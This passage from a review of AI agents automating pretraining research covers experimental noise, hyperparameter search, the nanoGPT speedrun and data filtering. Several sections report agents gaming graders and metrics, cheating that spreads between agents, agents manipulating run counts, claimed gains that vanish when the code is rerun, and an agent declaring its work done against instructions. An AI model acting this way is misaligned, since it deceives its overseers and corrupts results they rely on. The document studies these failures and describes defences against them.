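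A keep-or-discard loop makes the problem worse, because it stores the lucky score as the one to beat. The baseline and 100 useless changes make 101 runs, and the nth run has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. The agent will therefore keep about four of the changes:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

By then the loop has accepted four useless changes, and the score to beat is about 2.5σ too low. A change with a true gain of 1σ has only a 7% chance of beating that score, so the loop will now reject most small real improvements.

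If the old version is rerun for each comparison, a change no longer has to beat a lucky earlier result, but more useless changes are accepted. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, point out that a test that runs each version once accepts a useless change half the time. On their small model, it accepted a renamed variable 8 times out of 20.

Agents do not reliably notice any of this. The agent in The New Guard's account ran about 60 experiments with results within 0.005 bits per byte of the baseline before it measured the noise. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with their logs in 119 runs on post-training, chip design and training speed, and found that only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

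### Drift, overfitting and metric gaming

An agent can also run sound experiments on the wrong question. Cerebras left one overnight to find a way to run a very large model in a fifth of its normal memory, by loading parts of the network only when needed. The agent switched to testing how few of those parts the model needs to stay accurate. It disabled parts but left them in memory, so it saved no memory. Later experiments strayed further because the agent was working from its earlier notes, and Cerebras lost 12 hours of compute. Cerebras fixed the problem by clearing out the old notes, giving each experiment its own directory and checking progress more often. It reported no such drift in its pretraining test, which had one file, one metric and a fresh agent session for every experiment.

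The agent may also overfit to the validation set, the held-out text it uses to compare versions. After enough attempts, some changes may score best because they suit that text. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes agents that could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on other held-out data. A smaller validation set increases the risk. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested software that rewrites prompts. With 16 validation examples, the software appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

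Autoresearch is less exposed to this problem because it scores each model on a large amount of text. If the agent learns only whether each change passed, it also gets at most 100 bits of information about that text from 100 experiments. Seed noise is probably a bigger problem for Autoresearch.

Metric gaming means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that models do this because their training rewards whatever scores well, and most scores only approximate what people want. In a training loop, an agent could train on the validation text, edit the evaluation code or pick a lucky random seed. False speed-ups in GPU code are another form of metric gaming.

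The original autoresearch has little protection against cheating. The agent is told not to edit prepare.py, but Karpathy suggests running the agent without permission checks. The file that the agent may edit also enforces the five-minute limit and prints the final score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes agents that exploited a looser set-up in the company's earlier experiments on nanoGPT, another small model. Some of them manipulated the number of runs to pass a statistical test.

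### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their results, one agent's way of cheating a grader can spread to the others. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported on a trial in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through their shared library, and the agents used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

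*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Agents in a team could read their teammates' submitted code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

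Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next in 70% of cases, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

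Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had an obvious flaw to exploit, so the percentages don't predict how often pretraining agents would cheat. Models also differ in how often they cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But agents working together on a training project share the kind of record used in these experiments. The results suggest starting a fresh agent for each experiment and deleting a cheat from the record instead of marking it as rejected.

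### Checks that catch these faults

Repeating a comparison with different seeds helps distinguish a real gain from luck. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, the difference between the averages of m runs on each side has a standard error of σ√(2/m). For a true gain of 1σ to be three times that error, each side needs 18 runs, which takes three hours in total with five-minute runs on one GPU. Few ideas are worth that much compute, so the better agents in Prime Intellect's experiments tried an idea once, repeated borderline results on three seeds, and used eight only when the result looked promising.

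The number of attempts still matters, because each useless change an agent tries could pass a test by luck. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) measured the noise with three runs of the baseline and counted only differences of more than two standard deviations. About two out of 100 useless changes would pass that test as improvements. Prime Intellect's test was stricter and required the average of eight runs to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that submitted 100 useless recipes would still have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

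To guard against metric gaming, software has to stop the agent from tampering with the evaluator. Prime Intellect's agents could not change the eight seeds or the program that checked their claims, and they worked in a sandbox with no internet access except to their own model. A separate language model audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports. The company eventually stopped the hourly audits.

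An untouched test set reveals overfitting to the validation set. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the agent's workspace contains no test data, and only the human operator can run the final evaluation. Zhou and colleagues went further by not telling their agents that a second set of tests existed. If a team uses the test result to decide what to try next, the test set becomes another validation set, and the team needs a new test set.

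A rerun by someone else catches selective reporting. Zanolini and Le note that contestants in the public nanoGPT speedrun decide how many runs to make and which logs to post, but in a contest for GPU kernels, the organisers reran the top 25 entries at least three times on data the contestants had not seen. Rerunning the same code with new seeds will not reveal a bug or a leak of validation text, because the code will repeat it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* proposes a stricter test, in which a fresh agent has to rebuild the result from only a short description of the method and the training data.

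## Searching for better hyperparameters, optimisers and architectures

Many of the choices in a training recipe are hyperparameters. The learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, usually matters most. If the corrections are too large, the loss grows uncontrollably, and if they are too small, the run wastes compute. A schedule sets how the learning rate rises at the start of the run and falls towards the end. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each correction, and the initialisation sets the parameters' random starting values. Other choices are pieces of code, such as the optimiser's update rule, the layout of the layers, and the form of attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens.

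Researchers can't settle these choices one at a time, because they interact. For example, a larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate. They also can't try every combination. Three values for each of 14 settings make 4.8 million combinations, and testing them all in five-minute runs on one GPU would take 45 years.

### Search without a language model

In random search, a person lists the settings and a range for each, and software draws combinations at random. This is surprisingly effective. If 5% of the combinations are good enough, 60 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But random search doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones.

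Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results. After each run, the software fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried combination and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then runs the combination with the highest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(0, best score so far − new score)

The average is over the statistical model's predicted distribution of scores. Suppose the best score so far is 0.980 bits per byte. The model predicts 0.979 for combination A, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.982 for combination B, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected improvement is 0.0011 for A and 0.0015 for B. The software therefore runs B, which probably won't beat 0.980 but could beat it by a lot.

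TPE, a popular version of Bayesian optimisation, sorts past runs into good and bad ones and picks settings that are common among the good runs and rare among the bad. CMA-ES, which isn't Bayesian, draws combinations of settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving and reshaping the distribution towards the combinations that scored well.

### Agents and classical search on the same budget

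These methods are forms of AutoML, so they only choose among the listed settings, and a crashed run gives them nothing but a bad score. An agent can also read the error message, look up a paper or write a new optimiser. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) examines whether agents use this freedom, on the view that there is little value in an agent that only adjusts numbers within a fixed design.

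Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the two approaches on Karpathy's autoresearch. They gave each of nine methods 24 hours of GPU time and repeated each search three times. Their software extracted 14 settings from the training code, and they set the ranges by hand. The default recipe scored about 0.991 bits per byte. These are some of the results:

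| Search method | What it could change | Average best score | Standard deviation | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | all of train.py | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | all of train.py | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
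| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents don't beat classical search. That is clearly true of the agent that could change only the 14 settings, which made tiny adjustments around the default and did worse than random search. The case is weaker for the agent that edited code with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. It finished 0.0002 behind TPE, about a tenth of the variation between repeats, so the two tied. It also couldn't look up papers or documentation. However, the 24 hours excluded the time the language models took to respond, which favours the agents.

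The best result came from combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES ran the search, but on 30% of the runs the model received CMA-ES's current state and could replace its proposal. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences with attention over the whole text. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the GPU's circuits, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. With two other changes, that run set a new best score for the search. The language model helped most when it intervened only occasionally. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the runs, the average score was worse, at 0.9902.

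Some of a language model's apparent skill at tuning may come from its starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested this on tabular data. The language model's proposals brought no measurable gain on held-out data over the good default configuration it started from, and classical search from the same default caught up within a few trials. It therefore makes sense for an agent to use classical search for a known list of numerical hyperparameters, and to do the searching itself only to find changes that nobody has listed.

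### The nanoGPT speedrun

Most of the evidence about such changes comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public pretraining contest. Contestants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as they can on eight H100s. The rules fix the hardware, dataset and target, but contestants can change the rest of the recipe. The first model had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and took 45 minutes to train in May 2024.

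Machines of the same type differ slightly in speed, so a contestant times the old record's code and the new code on the same machine. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contestant's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new. The maintainer checked the difference of 0.52 seconds and subtracted it from the official time, which made the new record 85.58 seconds.

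In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by then. Together they had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, graded how original each idea was:

- Shallow changes, such as tuning a number or upgrading a library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise to adapt, gave a speed-up of about 21-fold.
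- Deep ideas and breakthroughs gave the remaining factor of about 1.5.

The only breakthrough was Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of each weight update across directions. Developers of large models later adopted it. One of the largest gains, 30%, came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library for attention. Contestants set the early records mostly with existing techniques. A third of the records after the first 20 relied on ideas that contestants had invented for the speedrun.

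The official history credits an AI agent, alongside a person, with four of the 77 records. METR rated none of the four as deep. Two improved kernels, one improved communication between GPUs and part of the network design, and one changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on shorter passages first. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the time of every record since January 2025. By those times, the four records made training 3.8% faster in total, or about 1% each, compared with an average of 1.4% for all 41 records from the first of the four to the last.

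The most interesting find was a bug in the compiled training code, which had been ignoring a setting called window_size. Station, an agent system from the company Dualverse AI, found it. People had missed the bug for months because the code still ran normally. A classical search would have kept testing values of window_size that had no effect.

These records are weak evidence of how original agents can be. METR found them similar to randomly chosen human records from the same period, but four records are too few to show a difference. Nobody has disclosed how much people directed the agents, how much compute the agents used, or how many attempts failed. Failed human attempts are not recorded either, although two contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

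### From reproducing records to remembering them

In 2025, agents struggled even to copy the speedrun's records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of these records into tasks. Each task gave an agent the code of one record and asked it to match the next. The score was the share of the speed-up that the agent recovered. For example, if people cut the time from 100 seconds to 90 and the agent cut it to 96, the agent recovered 40%.

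Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best result, 46%, came from an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini that had pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining each change. Individual hints often made DeepSeek-R1 do worse than it did without them, apparently because it wrote faulty code when attempting complicated changes. When the best agent had to continue from its own code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

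Newer models were trained on text about the contest, so their success from an old starting point may come from memory. In 2026 METR started some agents from record 12, which takes about five minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that people had introduced two records later. GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to those in three later records without mentioning the records. For its main test, METR started from record 78, set in March 2026, and found that none of the models it tested had knowledge of any later record.

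Even a recent starting point doesn't remove all contamination, because a model's training data may include a paper that describes a useful method. This contamination matters less to a company that wants a better recipe than to someone measuring whether agents can invent one.

### Two weeks on the optimiser track

The speedrun also has an optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the optimiser, schedules, initialisation and a few other settings, not the model or data. The standard version of Muon needs 3,500 steps.

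In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had the coding agents Codex (running OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) work on this track for two weeks. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs on 14,000 H200-hours of otherwise idle compute. Even at the H100's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that compute would cost $38,000. Claude got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

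The agents beat people by 60 steps, or 2%, but much of their progress came from human work. The best public record was 3,225 steps when the project started, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. People then cut it by 235 steps while the agents were running, and published their methods where the agents could read them. Claude's final recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant that another contestant had published. Claude found it only because its loop had stopped and it checked the contest's website again after the restart.

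Prime Intellect also tried a version in which every idea had to be new. The agents produced many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

People intervened about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check progress but sometimes to correct the agents. Early on, the agents treated beating 3,500 steps as the whole task, and someone had to tell them to keep improving on each new record. Despite instructions to continue, Claude repeatedly declared the work finished in its first session and sat idle for about 22 hours in total. Codex hardly ever stopped, but it could spend hours on small variations of the same settings.

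The agents also rejected methods too quickly. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without first retuning the learning rate, which can make a good optimiser look bad. In the first session they dropped the optimiser SOAP this way, although both final recipes use it. The agents also tended to add parts without checking whether the old ones still helped. Only about 5% of runs tested removing parts, but one thorough round of these tests, with some retuning, saved Claude about 20 steps.

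### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect's second campaign, in August 2026, tested what agents could find without reading other contestants' work. It made 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s and with no internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better recipe existed. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run of each model, including these:

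| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share of gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | not listed | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

The "gap" is the distance between the agents' starting point and the human record, which by August was 2,600 steps:

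share of gap closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

For Claude Fable 5, this share is 564/690, or 81.7%. The share depends heavily on when the comparison is made, because people kept improving the recipe after May and lowered the human record. Against May's record of 2,990, the same result would be 188%.

The baseline and human figures also come from different tests. The baseline qualified for the leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human figure comes from an open pull request, a proposed change that the maintainer had not yet accepted. If the stricter test added 40 steps to the human figure too, Fable 5's share of the gap would be 87%.

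The share also doesn't measure saved compute. Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but the optimiser track has no time limit, and a more complicated optimiser can make each step slower.

Much of Fable 5's lead came from working longer. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and, after a day, continued only the most promising one. These continued runs lasted for very different lengths of time. At 24 hours, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, but two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the ranking of Fable 5 and Opus 5 is uncertain. Both were about 200 steps ahead of the weakest models, which is too large a gap for luck to explain.

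The models mostly found the same ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on a method after one bad result, or blamed the method for their own bugs. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique this way. Stronger models retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved it 31 steps.

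In 42 runs, the agents also found that they could compare recipes more cheaply by running both on the same seed. Results from the same seed still vary a little, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, but they vary much less than results from different seeds. An agent can therefore detect a smaller difference between recipes for the same money.

Some agents investigated why a method had failed, which classical search can't do. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, tried the SOAP optimiser and got a loss of 4.79, against a baseline of about 3.31. It reproduced the fault on a tiny artificial problem and found that SOAP's updates pointed almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. A repair brought the loss down to 3.57, still worse than the baseline, and Kimi rejected SOAP with better evidence than the first run had given it.

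No run produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect doesn't know whether this is because of the contest or the models. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest how much agents gain from other people's ideas. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read about those ideas online, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could not. The two campaigns also differed in length and supervision, so internet access explains only part of the difference.

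### The expenditure horizon

A record doesn't show whether an agent was worth its cost. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the same money, and above it people do. The measure assumes that agents find the easy gains cheaply but run out of ideas sooner than people do, so an agent that never fell behind would have no expenditure horizon.

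METR first estimated what human progress on the speedrun costs. Two leading contributors said that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records added up to a 9.8% speed-up, so each 1% took 14 or 15 hours. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

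METR then had six models start from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds, and gave each a budget of about $10,000 and up to five days. The agents had constant access to 32 H100s, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR had to keep the timer and scoring code out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. At METR's rate of $2,500 of human labour per 1% speed-up, that amount buys a 1.3% speed-up, which the agent matched for the same spending. It then nearly stopped improving, reaching about 1.5% by the end of its budget, while $10,000 of human labour would have bought 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and finished at about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero because the gains recorded in their logs disappeared when METR reran their code.

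The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only part of this work. METR estimates that acceptable changes produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Opus 4.8's acceptable changes therefore gave a speed-up of about 0.9%, worth $2,250 of human labour, from a run that cost about $10,000. One rejected change froze part of the network just before the loss reached the target. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying how long each step took. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

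The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true cost is probably above $2,500. METR left out about 500 more hours that one contributor spent thinking and talking about the speedrun. That adds 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but these were small. Each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, and one said that a lack of ideas had limited them more than a lack of compute.

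For agents, by contrast, most of the cost was experiments. METR thinks a more economical set-up would make the agents cheaper but not much better, because they had already stopped finding large gains. METR also only tested agents working alone. A researcher who supplied the ideas and used an agent for the tuning might do better than either would alone.

The measure works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, as it had on the speedrun for more than a year. In October 2026 Brunborg reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger percentage gain than all the records since January 2025 combined. The machine's CPUs, previously mostly idle, build a table of the tokens that most often follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. At $2,500 per 1%, a gain of that size would be worth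 about $440,000 of labour, while METR estimated all the human work on the speedrun up to April at $250,000.

Part of that gain may be specific to the contest, since the table covers text that the model never sees in training. But the record came from using a neglected part of the machine in a new way. A longer search over the existing settings would not have found it, nor would the tuning that METR's agents mostly did.

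## Cleaning, filtering and mixing training data

The nanoGPT speedrun keeps the training text fixed, but changing the text can save more compute than changing the code. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the leaderboard for nanochat, Karpathy's small model, switching public datasets from FineWeb-Edu to Nvidia's ClimbMix cut the time to match GPT-2 by 27%. The two rounds of changes that Karpathy's agent found cut it by 18%.

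Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A team extracts the text from the pages, applies language filters and other simple rules, removes duplicates, scores the remaining pages for quality, and removes any test questions. It then decides how much to use from each source, and may have a language model rewrite some of the text. An agent can write and debug all this code because most bugs show up in the output within minutes, but finding out whether the output makes a better model takes a training run.

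### Testing a data choice

To compare two versions of a dataset, researchers train the same small model on each and keep everything else fixed, so any difference larger than seed noise comes from the data. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for image data. In 2024, DataComp-LM used the same rule in a competition for language model data, with a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. The organisers' own entry, DCLM-Baseline, kept about 3.8 trillion. Hugging Face also used small training runs to compare filters for FineWeb, its dataset from the same year.

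In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) follow FineWeb's method. They train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of each version of the data and average its scores on 12 benchmarks. By the 6ND rule, one such run takes 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about $290 of GPU time at $2.74 an hour. Changing the random seed moved the average by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so one run per version can reveal a gain of two points but not half a point.

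The choice of metric matters too, because loss on held-out text tends to be lower when the training text resembles it. Meng and colleagues applied a version of DataComp-LM's quality filter to ClimbMix. Training on the filtered data gave a much worse result on held-out ClimbMix text than training on a random selection (0.995 bits per byte against 0.948), but the two tied on a set of 22 benchmarks.

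### Extraction and rules

A web page arrives as HTML code, and extraction software has to separate the article from the menus and advertisements. Simple rules then remove most of the text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample survives DataComp-LM's filters:

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
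| Limit on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
| At least two common words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| All of these and similar rules | 13% |
| The same, plus duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

An agent is well suited to checking such rules. It can read hundreds of deleted pages, notice that a limit on repetition also deletes tables or computer code, and propose an exception. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese text, adds a check that doesn't require training a model. For each filter, its developers measured how well existing language models predicted 10,000 of the documents that the filter had removed. For two of the quality filters, these documents were harder to predict than the text that was kept.

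Text that is hard to predict can still be useful, though. *propella-1* (2026) notes that filters based on predictability favour text like Wikipedia and penalise code and conversation. It also cites a 2025 finding that standard filtering rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens, and that switching the rules off for high-quality documents made the trained models more accurate.

### Duplicates

The same article often appears on many sites. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends removing repeated web addresses and documents so that the model does not memorise them. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires a method such as MinHash, which *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used for Portuguese models.

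MinHash splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, turns each run into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents share the same smallest number equals their overlap J, which is the number of word runs they have in common divided by the number of different runs in the two together. The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b groups of r numbers. It flags two documents as duplicates if every number in at least one group matches:

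probability of a flag = 1 − (1 − J^r)^b

MinHash deduplication with 14 groups of 8 hashes has a 5% chance of flagging a pair of documents with an overlap of 0.5, a 77% chance at 0.75, and a chance of over 99.9% at 0.9. An agent can write the deduplication code and read flagged pairs to check the threshold.

Missed duplicates also distort the mixture by making a source look larger than it is. In a dataset of images with text, Hugging Face found a source with 19,208 entries but only 6,781 different examples.

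### Quality classifiers and the cost of labelling

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document. DataComp-LM trained one to recognise text resembling either posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply or a collection of instructions with answers. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B graded web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the grades.

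The large model doesn't grade every page because of the cost. Reading text takes about 2ND operations, a third of the 6ND that training takes. For the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, a 1-billion-parameter model needs

2 × 10⁹ × (15 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 0.5% of the training run's compute, or $42,000 at the example's prices. A 70-billion-parameter model needs a third as much compute as the training run, or about $3 million.

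The classifier needs more compute than this, because it also has to process the text it rejects. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, duplicate removal and the classifier together kept about a sixth of the text that passed the rules. A team that wants 15 trillion tokens might therefore have to process 90 trillion. That would take 3% as much compute as the training run with the small model and twice as much as the training run with the large one.

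By contrast, the large model can grade a sample of 500,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each for about $100, and a small classifier can grade the rest. *Tucano 2 Cool* did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and compared candidate classifiers on 20,000 held-out examples. *TBDFiltering* (2026) groups similar documents and uses a large model only where it cannot otherwise estimate their quality reliably.

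An agent can write the grading instructions, label examples and measure how well the classifier reproduces the labels. But a classifier can reproduce the labels perfectly and still select the wrong text. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, training on pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier graded 4 or 5 gave a score of 11.8, against 8.8 for pages graded 0 or 1. The higher-graded pages were better for training, but DCLM-Baseline, which used the other definition of quality, gave a still higher score of 13.8.

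### Removing test questions

If benchmark questions remain in the training text, the model can memorise the answers. Before training, Kang and colleagues' software checks each dataset for exact matches and long passages shared with benchmark questions. An agent can write such a check, but an agent that chooses the data shouldn't be able to change it, because it could easily game the metric by leaving benchmark questions in.

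Checks for benchmark questions in training data often have gaps. Hugging Face compared its training images with 14,616 benchmark images and removed about 167,000 examples, but it did not look for matching text. More than half of the questions in ScienceQA, one of its benchmarks, have no image, so this check could not detect them.

Rewriting training text with a model makes leaked test questions harder to find. Niklaus and colleagues found 841 contaminated documents per billion tokens in their web text and 735 after a model had rewritten it. Their check matches word sequences, so it can miss a question that the model reworded. A typical sign of a leak is a much higher score on a published test than on new questions of the same kind.

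### Filters designed by agents

In 2025, agents were poor at cleaning web text on their own. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 20 research tasks, 12 of them about data, mostly for fine-tuning. One task was to clean 100,000 web texts for pretraining within five hours. The agents scored between 5 and 13 on a scale where the reference solution scores about 80, and all four finished within 40 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 13 even with a description of the reference solution, so a lack of ideas doesn't fully explain its low score. It scored 81 on another task, which was to choose 800 mathematics problems for fine-tuning. Much stronger agents have appeared since.

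Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Darwinism Part II*, had language models design the cleaning rules and then tested the result by pretraining. They divided 672 billion tokens of academic web text into eight categories and ran 30 rounds on each:

1. One model reads 100 documents and lists their faults.
2. A second writes cleaning instructions.
3. A third applies them to 500 documents.
4. A fourth compares 50 of the results with the originals and rates them from 1 to 10.

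The highest-rated instructions mostly deleted leftover HTML, advertisements and repeated sentences, and protected equations, drug names and code. Mi and colleagues applied them to all the text, which left 504 billion tokens. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each. The average score over 18 benchmarks was 40.2 for the model trained on raw text, 41.2 for text cleaned with lower-rated instructions, and 44.1 for text cleaned with the highest-rated ones.

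Nearly 90% of the gain comes from four multiple-choice tests on which the raw-text model did little better than guessing. The average gain on the other 14 tests was 0.6 points. Some of the overall gain may therefore come from learning how to answer such tests rather than from knowing more. Scores fell on several tests of everyday language. The drop was 3.1 points on HellaSwag, in which a model picks how an everyday scene continues. Mi and colleagues suspect that the cleaning removed informal language. They did not remove test questions from the training data, though any that leaked in were probably in both versions.

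Cleaning the data took more compute than training one of the 3-billion-parameter models. The cleaning model, gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5 billion parameters per token, so reading the raw text and writing the clean version took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, while the training run took 9 × 10²¹. Mi and colleagues relied on ratings during the search because training a model for every set of instructions would have taken far more compute. Shorter training runs might not have helped, since the researchers found that the ranking of two versions can reverse as training goes on.

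Meng and colleagues did use training runs to guide the search. Their agents wrote 1,200 programs for selecting 2.6% of the ClimbMix dataset, and the software tested each by training four copies of a 125-million-parameter model for ten minutes. The best program scored 0.9475 bits per byte, against 0.9484 for random selection (lower is better). The advantage disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters (0.7065 against 0.7055), and no gain on benchmarks was statistically significant. Meng and colleagues emphasise that the agents beat filters designed by people, but those filters led to higher loss than random selection. Nvidia had already filtered ClimbMix, so there was probably little left to gain.

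Agents also tend to stay with their first workable idea. Kang and colleagues asked agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 image-and-text examples for fine-tuning. Within ten tries, Claude Code averaged 33.7 points, slightly above two published methods at 33.2 and 33.3. In one session, eight of the ten tries only varied an earlier idea, mostly by changing how much data came from each source. When the researchers required the agent to base every try on a published method, it found a better rule that beat the published methods with a tenth of the data.

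### Choosing the mixture

A mixture is the share of training tokens that comes from each source. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a method called RegMix, in which researchers trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of 17 sources, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from the shares. They then used the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted score. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) also used the losses recorded during each run and got better results with 128 models.

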